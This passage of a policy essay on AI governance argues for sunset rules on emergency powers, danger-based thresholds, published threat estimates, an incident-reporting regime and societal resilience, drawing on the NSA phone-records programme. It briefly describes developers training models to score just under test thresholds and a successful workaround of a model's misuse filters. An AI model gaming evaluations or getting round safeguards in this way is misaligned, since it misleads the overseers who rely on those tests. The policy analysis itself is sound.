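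If the whole FRONTIER Act expired, the commerce secretary would lose the emergency power but would no longer be barred from restricting models by other means, and could go back to sending private letters under export law. Congress should put an end date on only the emergency power and make the limits permanent. Ordinary rules, such as a duty to screen DNA orders, do not need an end date because lawmakers can amend them in the usual way.

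### Thresholds that can loosen

The training-compute thresholds in existing AI rules cover more and more models as computing gets cheaper. If thresholds were based on measured danger, restrictions could tighten when tests showed that models gave more help with misuse, and loosen when tests showed less or when the same help became available elsewhere.

Suppose a government restricts models that at least double a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task. The 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues put the gain at about 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes two, so the trial does not settle whether the models crossed the threshold. Whether the restriction stays then depends on who has the burden of proof. A sensible rule would keep a cheap, narrow measure until the whole range fell below two, and drop an intrusive one unless the whole range was above it. Under that rule,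 the 2025 figures would support keeping DNA screening but not identity checks on every chatbot user.

The rule would have worked against the phone records programme, which was extremely intrusive and had no demonstrated effect. But the programme was easier to judge than an AI model will be, because investigators could look back at closed cases.

Developers and agencies can also game thresholds. A developer that knows the test can train its model to score just under the limit, and an agency that wants more control can choose a test on which every model will exceed it. Secret tests, like those under Executive Order 14409, make cheating harder for companies but do not stop an agency from changing the limit. Officials should also compare test scores with what attackers are doing. If a test keeps rating models harmless while attacks that rely on them rise, the test is wrong.

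### Who says how large the threat is?

An agency that asks for a power should publish an estimate of how often the power will matter, so that the next review has something to check. Suppose the NSA had said in 2006 that the phone records would be decisive in one investigation a year. If that were right, the chance of seven years without a single such case would have been

e⁻⁷ ≈ 0.1%.

The board's finding would have almost refuted the estimate. If the agency had said one investigation every ten years, the chance of seven years without one would have been e⁻⁰·⁷, or about 50%, and the finding would have proved very little. Morell's claim about September 11 also concerns a rare benefit. It may be true, and it might even justify the programme, but anyone who relies on it cannot also tell the public that the programme is constantly stopping attacks.

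Estimates for AI misuse will be rougher, and officials will sometimes have to keep the evidence secret, but they can still publish the number. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Obama's review group recommended routinely disclosing general data on orders for phone records and implied that the government should not have classified the programme at all. The same reasoning applies to the unpublished parts of the White House framework for testing AI models.

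Independent reviewers with security clearance also need to read the secret evidence. Such reviewers settled the argument about the NSA's phone records program as far as anyone did, within eight months of the leak. In *The NSA, the Metadata Program*, Stone (2021) draws on his time in the review group to argue that the NSA needs constant and rigorous oversight. The oversight board had no full-time chairman until May 2013, and it lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. An AI reviewer would need fixed terms, its own budget and a duty to report on a schedule, because a review that starts after a leak comes too late.

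The body that measures the threat should not depend on the threat for its budget. In 2019 the NSA abandoned a system that did not work, so an agency's judgement of its own programmes has some value, but the administration still asked to keep the legal power to run it. Companies have the same conflict of interest. Even the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would depend on a developer for their next contract, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Companies could instead fund verification through a levy, and a public body could choose the verifier.

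### Incident reports

Deciding whether to renew an emergency measure requires a record of what has gone wrong. Ortega (2025) proposes in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that companies write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, arguing with evidence that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, inspect the model and require all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

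The definition is clever because it catches near misses. If a company claims that its filters stop novices from getting help with a virus, one successful workaround is an incident even if nobody is hurt. But the definition also gives companies a reason to make vague claims, which will produce fewer incidents than precise ones. The agency would therefore have to reject vague safety cases before release.

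Ortega's regime "ratchets upwards" as models become more dangerous, and each of its three phases adds duties. It needs equally definite rules for removing them. For example, a requirement that followed an incident could lapse after two years unless the agency found that it had prevented something. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the government define "triggers" for activating emergency plans. This recommendation has the same imbalance, and the plans should also specify when the emergency ends.

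Ortega models the regime partly on aviation, but gives one agency the power both to investigate and to impose changes. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can only recommend changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. Investigators can therefore fault a rule without criticising their own agency. An AI regime should separate the two powers in the same way.

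Since January 2026, a Californian law has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state is due to publish yearly summaries without company names from 2027, which would give Congress its first regular count of incidents. But counts can be hard to interpret. The two sides disagreed about what a sharp fall in the number of FBI searches meant, so each report should include the harm done and whether a safeguard worked.

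### Resilience

A government can also prepare society to absorb attacks, which requires no power over anyone's conversations. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For cyberattacks, resilience means prompt software repairs and backups that let a hospital keep working. For disease, it means clean indoor air, spare hospital capacity and vaccine factories that can switch products.

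Measures with everyday benefits often pay for themselves even if the feared attack never comes. Suppose, with invented figures, that better ventilation in schools and hospitals costs $1 billion a year and cuts the risk of an engineered epidemic by 2%. If such an epidemic has a 0.2% chance of happening each year and would cause $1 trillion in damage, the ventilation prevents an average of $40 million in damage a year, far less than it costs. But if it also prevents a tenth of the $15 billion that seasonal flu costs each year, it saves another $1.5 billion. People who disagree about AI and biological weapons can therefore still agree to fund it.

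Resilience may be too slow, though. New ventilation takes years to install, while AI companies release new models every few weeks. Software repairs are already behind, as the backlog from Project Glasswing shows. Temporary restrictions can give people time to make repairs, and they are easiest to end when their end date depends on when the repairs are finished. The early access in Executive Order 14409 works roughly like this, since it lets trusted partners strengthen their systems before a model's public release.

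Emergency powers also tend to stay after an emergency, while preparedness tends to lapse. Congress repeatedly extended Section 215 although nobody could show that the phone records helped, yet officials let the national stockpile of masks run down after 2009. Few people lobby for stockpiles in quiet years. Surveillance powers need an end date, and hospitals, laboratories and the volunteers who maintain shared software need funding that continues after the alarm fades.
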